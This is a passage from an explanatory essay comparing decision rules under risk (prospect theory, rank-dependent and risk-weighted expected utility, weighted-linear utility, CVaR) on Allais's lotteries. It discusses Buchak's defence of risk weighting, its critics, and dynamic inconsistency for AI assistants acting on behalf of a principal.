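For losses, the weighting function has the same form, with δ in place of γ, and applies to the probability of an outcome at least this bad. A λ above 1 means loss aversion.

Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters from 25 graduate students, who chose between gambles and sure amounts in three one-hour sessions. The median values were α = β = 0.88, λ = 2.25, γ = 0.61 and δ = 0.69. With these values, w has an inverse-S shape, steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between, so people overweight small chances and underweight large ones. The median student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at $78. For losses, attitudes to risk reversed. A 5% chance of losing $100 was as bad as losing $8 for certain, and a 95% chance was as bad as losing $84. Overweighting small chances can therefore lead the same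 person to buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

No rule about final wealth can reproduce the effect of the reference point. The students considered an even chance of losing $50 or winning $150. If the possible loss rose to $125, the median student wanted a possible gain of $301 to compensate. Tversky and Kahneman then added $150 to every amount, so that nobody could lose anything. The median student now wanted a possible gain of $401, which is $251 without the added $150.

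CPT is the best-known explanation of Allais's paradox, so it is surprising how badly the median parameters do on Allais's own lotteries. With a reference point of zero and prizes in millions, v($1m) is 1 and v($5m) is 5^0.88, or about 4.12. The weights are w(0.99) = 0.912, w(0.10) = 0.186 and w(0.11) = 0.195. Then

A: 1
B: 0.912 × 1 + 0.186 × (4.12 − 1) = 1.49
C: 0.195
D: 0.186 × 4.12 = 0.77

A chooser with these parameters takes B and D, as the EU chooser did, and the first choice isn't close. The weighting function is only partly responsible, since it gives the step from 99% to certainty about ten times as much weight as the step from 10% to 11%. But Allais's pattern would also require v($5m) to be between 1.05 and 1.47, which means an exponent of about 0.24 or less. Even the utility of 2 that worked for REU is too high here, because an inverse-S curve nearly doubles the 10% chance of the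 top prize, whereas r(p) = p² reduces it to 0.01. The chooser still takes B if the sure million is the reference point and winning nothing counts as a loss, because A then scores 0 and B about 0.54.

None of this refutes the theory. The students considered prizes of at most a few hundred dollars, so their nearly straight value function is weak evidence of how people value millions. Tversky and Kahneman also say that their weighting formula works well for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, but the choice between A and B depends on a 1% chance of nothing. The formula does better within its range. For the common-ratio problem with $3,000 and $4,000, the 1992 parameters predict a choice of the sure $3,000 in the first pair and the chance of $4,000 in the second, as most of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects chose.

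The miss matters for AI because designers often borrow the 1992 values. *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025) lists them as good parameters for an agent that plans with CPT. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, give them as typical values in a study where simulated humans and learning agents that represent humans play games against EU agents. Later evidence gives little reason to treat them as constants. In a meta-analysis of 607 estimates, Brown, Imai and colleagues put average loss aversion at 1.955, somewhat below the 1992 value of 2.25. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory Parameters*, call the variation between studies in the other parameters vast, and find that the measurement method predicts the results better than any other feature of a study.

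### Weighted-linear utility

Rank is not the only thing a weight can depend on. In weighted-linear utility, which the economist Chew Soo Hong introduced in 1983, each outcome has a fixed weight that depends on how good it is:

WLU = Σ pᵢw(xᵢ)u(xᵢ) / Σ pᵢw(xᵢ)

The weights w(xᵢ) are positive numbers attached to outcomes, not to probabilities. A cautious chooser gives bad outcomes larger weights. If both prizes have a weight of 1 and winning nothing has a weight of k, B scores 1.09/(0.99 + 0.01k), which is below A's score of 1 whenever k is greater than 10. D beats C for any positive k, so every k above 10 gives the Allais pattern. With k = 11, the scores are 1 for A, 0.991 for B, 0.0111 for C and 0.02 for D, almost the same as under REU.

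Weighted-linear utility satisfies betweenness, but REU does not. Betweenness is the principle that someone who is indifferent between two lotteries should also be indifferent between either of them and letting chance decide which one she gets. Under weighted-linear utility, a lottery scores v exactly when Σ pᵢw(xᵢ)(u(xᵢ) − v) = 0, so if two lotteries both score v, any mixture of them does too. Under REU, with r(p) = p² and utility equal to the amount in pounds, a sure £25 and an even chance of £100 are both worth £25. A coin flip between them gives a 25% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of £25 and a 25% chance of £100, which is worth only 0.5625 × 25 + 0.0625 × 75 = £18.75.

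Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, argue that betweenness is a compelling requirement of rationality and recommend weighted-linear utility to philosophers partly for this reason. Betweenness is less accurate as a description of how people choose. Camerer and Ho (1994), in *Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability*, found widespread violations, though they were less systematic when the experimenters presented the mixture in two steps.

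Williamson and Bottomley also argue that attitudes to risk should be able to change with the stakes. In REU, r is the same for small and large prizes, so any difference must come from the utilities. Clatterbuck and colleagues quote the pair's example of a weight function, w($x) = 1/(1 + ⁴√x), in which the weight on a prize falls further below the weight on $0 as the prize grows. Suppose that utility equals the dollar amount. With prizes of $1 million and $5 million, B is worth about $956,000, and the chooser takes A and D. With prizes of $1 and $5, B is worth about $1.30, and she takes B and D. This fits Huck and Müller's finding that the Allais pattern is more common with large prizes.

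Unlike RDU, this rule can violate dominance. Suppose the weights on nothing and $1 million stay at 11 and 1, but the weight on $5 million falls to 0.4. A 10% chance of $5 million then scores 0.008 and a 10% chance of $1 million scores 0.010, so the chooser would prefer the smaller prize at the same odds. To prevent this, a designer who fits the weights to someone's choices must ensure that w(x)(u(x) − v) rises with x for every score v that a lottery could have.

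### Conditional value at risk

Engineers and financial institutions often control risk with a simpler measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average result in a chosen worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 5%. In its worst 5% of cases, B pays nothing one time in five and $1 million the other four times, so its CVaR at that level is $800,000.

Although it looks like a different kind of rule, CVaR is RDU with money at face value and a particular weighting function. If q is the fraction of cases that count,

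w(p) = max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/q)

The weight is zero until the probability of doing at least this well exceeds 1 − q, then rises linearly to 1. For q = 0.05, w(0.99) is 0.8 and w(0.10) is 0, which gives the same $800,000 for B. REU does not allow this function because r must increase everywhere.

The flat stretch is a serious drawback for an agent that uses CVaR alone. The agent takes A in the first choice but is indifferent in the second, because C and D both pay nothing in their worst 5% of cases. It is also indifferent between D and having no lottery ticket. CVaR never ranks a dominated option above the one that dominates it, but it can rank them equally. A larger fraction q doesn't produce the Allais pattern either, because D overtakes C only when q exceeds 90.25%, and B overtakes A at the same point.

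*Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* (2013) illustrates independence with a driver who must cross a bridge before choosing between two roads, and who faces a long detour if the bridge is closed. Suppose one road always takes 60 minutes, while the other takes 50 minutes on nine trips out of ten and 100 on the tenth. A navigation system that minimises the average of the worst 10% of journey times picks the steady road. If the bridge has a 20% chance of being closed, all of the worst 10% of journeys involve the detour, so the system ranks the two roads equally.

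### What a designer would have to estimate

These are the scores side by side. They are comparable only within a row.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 1 | 1.09 | 0.11 | 0.20 | B and D |
| REU, r(p) = p² | 1 | 0.990 | 0.0121 | 0.02 | A and D |
| CPT, 1992 parameters | 1 | 1.49 | 0.195 | 0.77 | B and D |
| Weighted-linear, weight of 11 on nothing | 1 | 0.991 | 0.0111 | 0.02 | A and D |
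| CVaR, worst 5%, in $ millions | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | A, then a tie |

REU and weighted-linear utility give the same answers here for different reasons, so an assistant cannot tell from these choices which rule its principal follows. It would need to see other choices, such as ones involving the same gambles at lower stakes or a mixture of two gambles she likes equally.

Assuming the wrong rule can also give the assistant false beliefs about her. Neth describes Bob, whose utility is linear in money. Bob knows that a coin is fair, but his r(0.5) is 0.1, so he will pay no more than 10 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if the coin lands heads. An assistant that assumed he was an EU maximiser would wrongly conclude that he thinks heads has a 10% chance. Neth proposes first looking for events that Bob considers equally likely. If Bob doesn't mind whether the prize is on heads or on tails, he must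 give each a probability of one half, whatever his attitude to risk. If the assistant already knows his utilities, it can then work out r(0.5) from the price he will pay for the bet.

Published parameters could spare a designer some of this work, but they describe people in general. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, tested how well they predict new subjects' certainty equivalents for two-outcome lotteries over gains, measuring the share of predictable variation each theory captured. With parameters from the literature, CPT captured 66% of the share it captured when fitted to the subjects' own answers, and EU captured 85% of its own fitted share. The published parameters were less suitable for losses. The problem is harder for a single principal because individual answers are unstable. When Tversky and Kahneman repeated six of their gambles in a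 later session, the two sets of valuations had an average correlation of only 0.55.

Every rule in the final table gives each lottery a single score, so the rules satisfy completeness and transitivity, as long as the reference point in CPT stays fixed.

| Rule | What it changes in EU | What it keeps | Purpose | What to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Nothing | Independence, betweenness, dominance | Both description and advice | Utilities |
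| RDU | Weights depend on probability and rank | Dominance; independence when all options rank the states alike | Mostly description | Utilities and w |
| REU | The same as RDU | The same as RDU | Advice | Utilities and r |
| CPT | Weights depend on rank, separately for gains and losses; value depends on a reference point | Dominance, for a fixed reference point | Description | Reference point, α, β, λ, γ and δ |
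| Weighted-linear utility | Weights depend on how good the outcome is | Betweenness; dominance if the weights do not fall too fast | Advice, for Williamson and Bottomley | Utilities and a weight for every outcome |
| CVaR | Only the worst cases count; money counts at face value | Never ranks a dominated option higher, but may tie | Limiting losses | The fraction q and the probabilities of rare bad results |

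## Buchak's argument that risk weighting is rational, and her critics

RDU and REU share a formula, so treating REU as advice about how to choose requires a further argument. Buchak gave one in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, and critics have challenged nearly every step. If her argument succeeds, an assistant that copies its principal's pure risk aversion is helping the principal pursue their ends in a reasonable way, but otherwise it may be repeating the principal's mistake.

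### A third judgement besides values and beliefs

Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, describes someone choosing between a risky start-up and a dull but stable job. The stable job has a utility of 4 for certain. These are his beliefs and values about the start-up:

| Result | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| It fails | 20% | 1 |
| Moderate success | 50% | 4 |
| Great success | 29% | 6 |
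| Amazing success | 1% | 7 |

The start-up has an expected utility of 4.01, so someone who maximizes expected utility narrowly prefers it. With r(p) = p² it scores 3.10, and with r(p) = √p it scores 4.88. Two people who agree completely about how likely and how good each result is could therefore still disagree about which job to take. Buchak thinks neither is necessarily making a mistake.

Buchak starts from the idea that decision theory is about taking effective means to one's ends. A person has to judge how much she values each end and how likely each option is to achieve it. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak points out that these judgements do not settle a choice between something fairly good for certain and a chance of something much better. The person must also decide how much a secure minimum matters to her compared with the possibility of doing very well. EU theory requires everyone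 to settle this in the same way, by weighting each possible improvement in proportion to its probability. Buchak objects that a theory which lets people have their own values and beliefs should not fix this third judgement without an argument.

An EU theorist could reply that values and beliefs are the inputs to a decision, and that a theory of rationality should specify how to combine them. Buchak allows that there may be good arguments for weighting in proportion to probability. Her case therefore depends largely on how well she can answer her critics' arguments for it.

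For Buchak, r describes how people go about getting what they want. A cautious chooser can want the same things as a bolder one, and Buchak denies that r is a desire for safety as a separate good alongside money. Nor is r a distorted belief, a kind of pessimism. Neth's Bob would pay no more than 10 cents for a chance to win a dollar on a coin toss, even though he knew that the coin was fair.

Buchak supports this separation with a theorem. If someone's preferences satisfy axioms weaker than those of EU theory, exactly one probability function and one risk function fit them, along with utilities that are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. An observer with enough data could therefore distinguish the three attitudes. The theorem shows that r is a distinct feature of a person's preferences, but not that it is reasonable.

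The means-ends argument puts one limit on r. If every possible improvement counts in an option's favour, r must rise everywhere, so a chooser may not consider only the worst case. However, Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, allows the weights to be infinite, so that the worst outcome takes priority over all the others while every other improvement still counts. He thinks this version preserves Buchak's motivation. If so, her argument would also permit someone to turn down a near-certain fortune because of a tiny risk of ending up a penny worse off.

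### Rabin's theorem and small bets

Buchak also draws on Rabin's theorem about small bets. The version described earlier assumed that a person would refuse a bet at every level of wealth, but another version assumes this only over a limited range of wealth. Suppose a risk-averse EU maximiser refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever her lifetime wealth is below $350,000. With $340,000, she must then also refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670. In the abstract of *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), Rabin calls EU "an utterly implausible explanation" for appreciable risk aversion over modest stakes.

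A risk function avoids this result. If someone values every dollar equally and her r(0.5) is 0.48, she refuses the small bet, which scores −$1.60, and accepts the large one, which scores about $303,000.

Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, thinks the theorem is less damaging to EU as a theory of individual rationality. For one person at one time, the assumption is about what she now thinks she should choose if she were richer or poorer. Armendt says he might refuse the $100 bet at his current wealth but would take it if he had another $100,000. The theorem then doesn't apply to him, although it remains a problem for economists who use one utility curve to describe many people with different amounts of money.

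Even where the theorem counts against EU, it doesn't follow that REU is right. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that similar arguments apply to non-expected-utility theories in general. One difficulty for REU is that unrelated uncertainty about a person's wealth can change whether she should accept a bet. Suppose r(p) = p². The score of a gamble then equals the average of the worse of two independent tries at it, because the chance that both tries reach a given level is the square of the chance that one does. Take an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. Someone with this risk function, who values every dollar equally and is certain of the rest of her wealth, scores the bet at −$47.50 and should reject it. But if the rest of her wealth is uncertain for unrelated reasons, along a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1,000, adding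 the bet raises her overall score by about $1.90, so she should accept it.

Most people's finances are less certain than that, so REU can explain why they refuse small bets only if they consider each bet in isolation. But an EU chooser who ignored the rest of her wealth might refuse them too. Rabin suspected that loss aversion was part of the explanation, and REU has no reference point from which to measure losses.

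### One risk function for everything

Armendt mainly doubts that a person should use the same r for everything they do. He compares two gambles with the same odds. One could win or lose 10 units of utility, where 10 units is about as good as an unexpected $100. The other could win or lose a billion units, and losing them is something like a slow death by torture. REU requires the same weights in both. Because the stakes are already in units of utility, the diminishing value of money can't justify extra caution about the second gamble. REU therefore treats it as irrational to be more cautious about torture than about $100, and Armendt questions whether it is.

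Armendt compares this with traffic laws. Suppose Ohio requires drivers to obey the posted speed limit, while California lets each driver depart from it however she likes, provided she does so in the same way on every road. California is more lenient, but its uniformity requirement still needs a justification. Armendt reports one from Buchak's book, which suggests that if people had different risk functions for different areas of life, it would be hard to explain how they could compare gambles across those areas. He isn't convinced, and weighted-linear utility supports his doubt, because it lets caution grow with the stakes and still gives every gamble a score on a single scale.

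Gains and losses raise a similar problem. Many people would take a sure $490 over an even chance of winning $1,000, but would rather face an even chance of losing $1,000 than lose $490 for certain. For someone who values every dollar equally, r(0.5) would have to be below 0.49 in the first choice and above 0.51 in the second. Buchak doesn't claim that REU covers these preferences. But as Armendt notes, if a rational person may care about her overall strategy, she may reasonably care about where the strategy starts.

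### Pettigrew's finer descriptions

Pettigrew accepts the preferences that Buchak wants to permit, but argues that EU permits them already. He counts the gamble that led to an outcome as part of the outcome, so that a million dollars from lottery B may have a different utility from a million dollars from A. He then builds the REU weights into the utilities. Each new utility is the old one multiplied by the outcome's weight and divided by its probability. For lottery B, with r(p) = p², the results are:

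| Outcome of B | Probability | REU weight | Old utility | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 0.0199 | 0 | 0 |
| $1 million | 89% | 0.9701 | 1 | 1.09 |
| $5 million | 10% | 0.0100 | 2 | 0.20 |

The ordinary expected utility of the new numbers is 0.89 × 1.09 + 0.10 × 0.20, or 0.990, which is B's score under REU. The same method works for any gamble. In her book, Buchak doubted that such a scheme could be consistent, because two equally good outcomes can be ranked in either order and so receive different weights. She concedes in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that Pettigrew solved this problem by grouping such outcomes together.

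She still objects that the new utilities do not measure anything recognisable. In the table, winning $5 million from B has a lower utility than winning $1 million from B, although anyone who entered the lottery would rather win the larger prize. The order also depends on the arbitrary choice of zero. Subtracting 2 from each old utility changes no preferences, but the new utilities become −3.98, −1.09 and 0, so the $5 million has the highest utility again.

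The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends fine-grained descriptions of outcomes against the charge of "redescribing", since it is not obvious why a list of material goods should be the default description. His point is fair in general and helped with the example of the disappointing film about Venice, but it doesn't help much here, because nobody could work out the utility of "$5 million from B" without first knowing the person's risk function. Pettigrew and Buchak accept the same choices as rational, so an assistant's designer doesn't need to settle their dispute.

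Pettigrew's other argument is about best estimates, and he also summarises it in a blog post, *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014). Buchak illustrates the argument with a coin. A bet on heads or on tails yields 100 units of utility if it wins and none if it loses, and not betting yields 50. An EU chooser values all three options at 50. A cautious chooser, with r(p) = p², values each bet at 25 and not betting at 50. However the coin lands, the EU chooser's squared errors add up to 5,000 and the cautious chooser's to 6,250.

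Buchak replies that a cautious chooser does not regard all errors as equally bad. Such a chooser cares most about the case where the bet pays nothing, and in that case 25 is closer than 50 to the actual payoff. Buchak also says that the scores are meant to rank options, not to forecast results. She accepts the drawback that we can no longer describe an REU chooser as trying to estimate accurately how well each option will turn out. This drawback seems tolerable, because an assistant can forecast that a bet will pay 50 on average and still rank it below a sure 40 for a cautious principal, as long as its designer keeps the forecast separate from the choice.

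### Whether a sure million is safe

The most serious objection comes from Thoma and the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg, who argued in 2017 that REU has trouble with the Allais choices themselves. Unlike EU, REU can give different answers depending on how we group the outcomes. With r(p) = p², a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 units of utility scores 5/9. But if we first treat the two lower outcomes as a coin flip, which scores 1/4, and then evaluate a two-thirds chance of 1/4 and a one-third chance of 2, the score is 4/9. Buchak therefore says that the theory applies only to final outcomes, which settle everything the person cares about.

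A million dollars is not a final outcome, because someone who receives it may still fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit. Thoma and Weisberg replaced each prize with a bell curve of possible lives, centred on the utilities from Buchak's own example (0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million). They gave each curve a standard deviation of 0.2, which they considered implausibly small. With r(p) = p², the scores become:

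| Lottery | Prizes as final outcomes | Prizes as uncertain lives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.887 |
| B | 0.990 | 0.900 |
| C | 0.0121 | −0.079 |
| D | 0.02 | −0.073 |

The chooser now takes B and D, as an EU chooser would. A loses its advantage because it no longer guarantees anything. Thoma and Weisberg tried other powers of p and found none that restored the Allais pattern at this standard deviation. A standard deviation of 0.1 allows the pattern, for example with an exponent of 2.05. But a standard deviation that small implies a chance of less than one in 10²³ that someone who wins a million will end up with a life no better than she would have expected without the money.

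In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) first responds by adjusting the model. She argues that for most people $5 million is less than twice as good as $1 million, and treats it as 1.3 times as good. She also makes the curves lopsided, arguing that a million dollars makes the worst lives much less likely. With these changes, r(p) = p² produces the Allais pattern again, apparently with a standard deviation of 0.17.

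In their 2020 response, Thoma and Weisberg showed that the lopsided curve has a standard deviation of about 0.106, and that 0.17 is a different parameter of the curve. The chance that the million leaves someone no better off than she would have expected to be without it is still only about one in three million. They put Weisberg's chance of dying prematurely in the coming year at about 4,000 times that. They also saw no reason for the lopsided shape, because a million dollars makes the best lives more likely as well. The ratio of 1.3 is questionable too, because on the logarithmic utility function that Buchak compares her ratios with, a ratio that low would require the chooser to start with total wealth of only about $5,000.

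Buchak's other answer is that people treat Allais's problem as a thought experiment in which the prizes stand for things that are good in themselves. On that reading, REU justifies their reasoning. She concedes that if the prizes are really further gambles, people are misapplying that reasoning and REU does not capture their preferences. Thoma and Weisberg reply that the prizes in real choices are always further gambles, since even someone who wins a holiday still faces all the other risks in her life. They challenge defenders of REU to find a common decision in which its advice differs much from EU's. If there are none, people might as well use EU, which is easier to calculate.

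The challenge is hard to answer for everyday choices, including Kate's. Considered alone, trying for Restaurant A scores 0.625 and Restaurant B scores 1. The rest of her life can then be added, again as a bell curve unrelated to the dinner. If the curve's standard deviation exceeds about 1.6 times the value of a dinner at B, trying for A scores higher under the same risk function. Almost everyone's future is more uncertain than that, so if Kate applied REU the way Buchak says she should, she would usually make the same choice as Nate.

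The challenge is easier to meet when the decision accounts for much of the uncertainty in someone's life. If almost all of a person's wealth is in her pension, the other risks she faces may be too small to cancel out her caution about how to invest it. An assistant would still have to know about those other risks to apply the theory. Buchak accepts that REU choosers need more information than EU choosers and regards this as a merit of the theory, but it is a practical burden for an assistant with access only to a bank account or a calendar.

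### Choices made only once

An older defence of EU appeals to the long run. Over many independent gambles of similar size, the average result will almost certainly be close to the expectation, so someone who maximises expected utility will almost certainly come out ahead. If Kate tried for Restaurant A on a single night, she would have a 50% chance of doing better than by booking B. If she tried for A every night instead of booking B every night, her chance of doing better overall would be 62% over ten nights and 97% over a hundred.

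This is a good reason to consider repeated choices together, but it doesn't favour EU over REU. An REU chooser who evaluates the whole series also becomes more willing to take risks as the series gets longer. With r(p) = p², she prefers trying for A every night to booking B every night if the series lasts at least eight nights.

The argument has little force when there is no series of gambles. Buchak (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, introduces her theory with choices such as whether to pursue a career that may not work out, marry the person one is dating or start a family. Nobody makes these choices often enough for the results to average out. A defender of EU could reply that a life contains many different gambles, and that good and bad luck will balance across them. That is plausible for dinners and small purchases, but it fails when one gamble is much larger than the rest, or when losing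 it would leave a person unable to take later ones.

The problem is clearest when probabilities are very small. Suppose someone must choose between a sure benefit and a one-in-a-billion chance of something two billion times as good. EU requires her to gamble. If she faced this choice every day for eighty years and always gambled, she would have about one chance in 34,000 of ever winning. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, counts such requirements among the problem cases for maximising expectations, because preferring the gamble seems at best optional.

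### Required, permitted or only understandable

Buchak argues only that risk weighting is rationally permissible, mainly by rebutting the arguments that it is irrational. Nobody in this debate claims that rationality requires the Allais pattern. Buchak regards people who maximize expected utility as rational too, so her theory gives an assistant no reason to make a risk-neutral principal more cautious.

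One of those arguments appeals directly to independence. Ahmed imagines someone who prefers lottery ticket X to ticket Y. She can choose a bet that gives her X if a coin lands heads or a bet that gives her Y if it lands heads, and both bets have the same result on tails. It seems obvious that she should choose the bet with X, yet REU allows her to choose the other. For example, let X be an even chance of £100 and Y a sure £24. With r(p) = p² and utility equal to the amount in pounds, X is worth £25, so she prefers it to Y. If tails pays £24, the bet with X is worth only £18.25, while the bet with Y guarantees £24, so she prefers the bet with Y. Her reversal looks like a blunder when we describe it in terms of tickets and coins, but it looks more sensible once we notice that the bet with X would mean giving up a guaranteed £24. The example shows what Buchak has to deny, but it is unlikely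 to persuade anyone who values guarantees.

People's own reasons give Buchak some support. In two experiments from 1968 that Buchak cites, about 40% of subjects chose the Allais pattern, but 80% in one experiment and 50% in the other judged the reasoning behind it more logical than Savage's. She also points out that people tend to keep their Allais choices after hearing the case against them, though the results of the later experiments on self-correction are less clear. Not everyone who shows the pattern does so for the reason REU describes. The philosopher James Joyce attributes it to loss aversion and a shifting sense of the status quo. In a small study that used health outcomes instead of money, 14 of 38 people showed the pattern, and seven of them explained both choices. Two gave reasons that fit rank-dependent weighting, two gave reasons closer to Joyce's account, and three gave a mix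 of both.

Buchak's case that risk weighting is permissible is strongest for a large, one-time gamble that decides much of how a person's life will go. It is weaker for Allais's lotteries, unless the prizes really are final outcomes, and weakest for small everyday risks. Caution about small risks is easy to understand, but the cautious choice usually ranks lower even under REU. In a review of *Risk and Rationality*, Briggs (2015) suggests that REU might supplement EU instead of replacing it, with different standards of rationality for different circumstances.

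A designer who wants an assistant to copy a principal's caution needs to show only that the caution is rationally permitted, not that it is required. The assistant then has no grounds to correct it as an error, but the designer must still learn the risk function from the principal, since Buchak's argument allows so many. If the caution is understandable but not rationally permitted, the assistant has a reason to check with the principal before acting on it. Kate's assistant might start by asking how much she would mind a wasted evening. If its utility for her is below zero by more than half the value of a dinner at B, booking the table also maximizes expected utility.

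## An agent that faces Allais's choice in stages

Allais asked people to make each choice once, before anyone drew a ticket. AI agents usually act in steps and learn something between steps, which causes problems for any rule that violates independence.

Suppose that a principal holds one of Allais's hundred tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 win $1 million. If hers turns out to be one of the first eleven, her assistant must choose between a sure $1 million and a gamble with ten chances in eleven of $5 million and one of nothing. A plan to take the sure million amounts to lottery A, and a plan to gamble amounts to lottery B. With r(p) = p² and a utility of 2 for $5 million, the plans score as follows:

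| When the assistant evaluates | Sure million | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | 1 | 0.9901 |
| After learning that the ticket is one of the first eleven | 1 | (10/11)² × 2 = 1.653 |

Before the draw, the improvement from $1 million to $5 million has a weight of 0.01, and the drop from $1 million to nothing has a weight of 0.0199. After the draw, these weights are 0.826 and 0.174, so the comparison reverses. This is dynamic inconsistency, which means making a plan and later preferring to abandon it, though nothing unexpected has happened. An EU chooser with the same utilities prefers the gamble by 0.09 before the draw and by 0.818 after it. The first number is 11% of the second, so the two can never have opposite signs.

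### Drifting, foreseeing and keeping to the plan

Decision theorists call a planner naive if it follows whatever plan looks best at the moment. A naive assistant plans to take the sure million but then gambles. Its principal ends up with lottery B, which the assistant had valued at 0.0099 less than A.

A trader could exploit this with a series of trades called a money pump. Suppose the principal already owns lottery B. The assistant will pay any fee below 0.0099 to exchange it for A, or below $9,900 if utility is proportional to money up to the first million. If the ticket is one of the first eleven, the assistant will then pay up to 0.653 to get the gamble back, which leaves the principal with lottery B again, minus both fees. Whichever ticket is drawn, the principal would have been better off if the assistant had done nothing.

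A sophisticated planner predicts what it will do later and treats that as fixed. It knows it will gamble if it gets the chance, so it will pay up to 0.0099 before the draw to remove the gamble. If it can't remove the gamble, it ends up with lottery B, as the naive planner does, but it expected to. *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2010) shows that a person's initial preferences among whole decision trees are enough to identify this kind of planning. So an assistant could find out whether its principal plans this way by asking if she would pay to remove a later option.

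A resolute planner chooses the best plan at the start and carries it out. It takes the sure million, pays nobody and gets the full score of 1.

### Paying to avoid free information

Now suppose that the assistant can choose between A and B immediately, or can first learn, for free, whether the ticket is one of the first eleven. If it chooses immediately, it takes A and scores 1. If it is sophisticated, it knows that it would gamble after learning this, so it values waiting at 0.9901, which is 0.0099 less than choosing immediately. It would therefore give up as much as 0.0099 to avoid the free information.

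An EU chooser never has a reason to do this. She can always ignore the news, and if it changes her choice, the change raises her expected utility as she calculated it beforehand.

The REU assistant's aversion applies only to partial information. If it could learn the exact ticket number, it would take $5 million on tickets 2 to 11 and $1 million on all the others. This plan scores 1.01, so the assistant would give up as much as 0.01 of that score to learn the number. But people use assistants largely to look things up before acting, and a principal who discovered that her assistant had paid to avoid seeing a free forecast would probably think it was broken.

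*Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (Briggs 2015) gives a harsher example, in which the information comes with a small bonus, here worth 0.005. The sophisticated assistant expects that if it accepts, it will end up with B plus the bonus, worth 0.9951, so it refuses and takes plain A. But it could have accepted the information and then taken the sure million, which would have left its principal 0.005 better off on every ticket. Briggs concludes that the assistant has followed a dominated strategy.

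Buchak replies that the better strategy was never available to a sophisticated chooser, because it could not choose both steps at once. She compares the steps to decisions by two different people, one who decides whether to accept the information and another who decides what to do with it. Each does the best they can given what the other will do, and both end up worse off than they might have been, but on the usual view in game theory neither has been irrational. Buchak concedes that someone who adopts REU can't hold both that sophisticated choice is correct and that following a dominated strategy over time is irrational.

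### Hammond's argument for expected utility

In 1988, the economist Peter Hammond turned cases like these into a general argument for EU. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Grilo, 2026) presents a summary of the argument that the AI model Claude wrote and Hammond called very good. The most important premises are that only consequences count and that an agent should treat each choice point as a fresh start. Under the first, if two decision trees make the same consequences achievable, an agent should end up with the same ones in both, even if the trees branch differently. Under the second, which could be called the fresh-start premise, what an agent does at a choice point should not depend on how it got there, so it should treat the rest of the tree as a new problem. Hammond also requires the agent's rule to cover every finite decision tree.

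The independence axiom follows. Suppose an agent takes L when it can have either L or M. Now suppose a draw comes first and may give it N instead of that choice. By the fresh-start premise, the agent still takes L if it reaches the choice, so overall it gets a mixture of L and N. If it instead makes a single choice between that mixture and the same mixture with M in place of L, the achievable consequences are the same, so it must take the mixture with L. This holds for any N, as the axiom requires. If small changes in the odds also never cause sudden changes in what is acceptable, the agent must maximise expected utility.

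The naive and sophisticated planners accept the fresh start. They violate the premise about consequences, because they choose A in a single choice but end up with B when the choice comes in stages. The resolute planner gets A in both cases but rejects the fresh start. Hammond uses "consequentialism" for the premise about consequences, while the forum post *On The Independence Axiom* uses it for the fresh start. When the post recommends giving up consequentialism, it is therefore recommending resolute choice.

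### Risks already borne

The economist Mark Machina argued against the fresh-start premise in 1989. In his best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, and she would rather toss a coin than choose which child gets it. Her daughter wins the toss. If only the future counted, the mother would want to toss again, because she still prefers a toss to giving the treat to either child directly. She doesn't, because her son has already had his chance.

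Machina argues that a risk can matter to a person after she has borne it. On his view, the assistant should keep counting the ticket's 89% chance of a million even though that chance has just failed to pay out. The plan with the sure million is still worth 1 and the plan with the gamble 0.9901, so the assistant still prefers the sure million when it reaches the choice.

The example of the mother is persuasive because she cares about fairness, and an EU theorist could include a fair toss in the description of the outcome. The view is harder to accept when only money is involved. Two clients with the same savings and the same risk function might face the same choice between a sure million and the gamble. One has just missed an 89% chance of a million. The other has just escaped an 89% chance of nothing, as in lotteries C and D. On Machina's view, the assistant should take the sure million for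 the first client and gamble for the second, but it would have trouble explaining this to either of them.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in a 1990 book. A resolute agent may have to act against its current preferences, and several philosophers doubt that this can be rational. Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, thinks it can be, at least on Buchak's theory. On that theory, only the utilities of outcomes express what a person is trying to achieve, so a person can act against a later preference between gambles without giving up any goals.

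### Software that can bind itself

People find it hard to stick to plans that no longer appeal to them, but a program can store its plan and run it. This weakens Briggs's objection, because an assistant that can fix its later action can choose the better strategy in a single act. It can accept the information and the bonus, commit to the sure million, and score 1.005. It also weakens Buchak's defence of the sophisticated chooser. If an assistant can bind itself without losing anything, it can no longer justify refusing the bonus on the grounds that the better strategy was unavailable.

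*On The Independence Axiom* connects this with research on "updateless" agents, which choose one policy for all the observations they might make and don't re-evaluate it afterward. It quotes the researcher Scott Garrabrant's objection that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that people stop caring about the possibilities an observation has ruled out. An updateless agent with this risk function would take the sure million.

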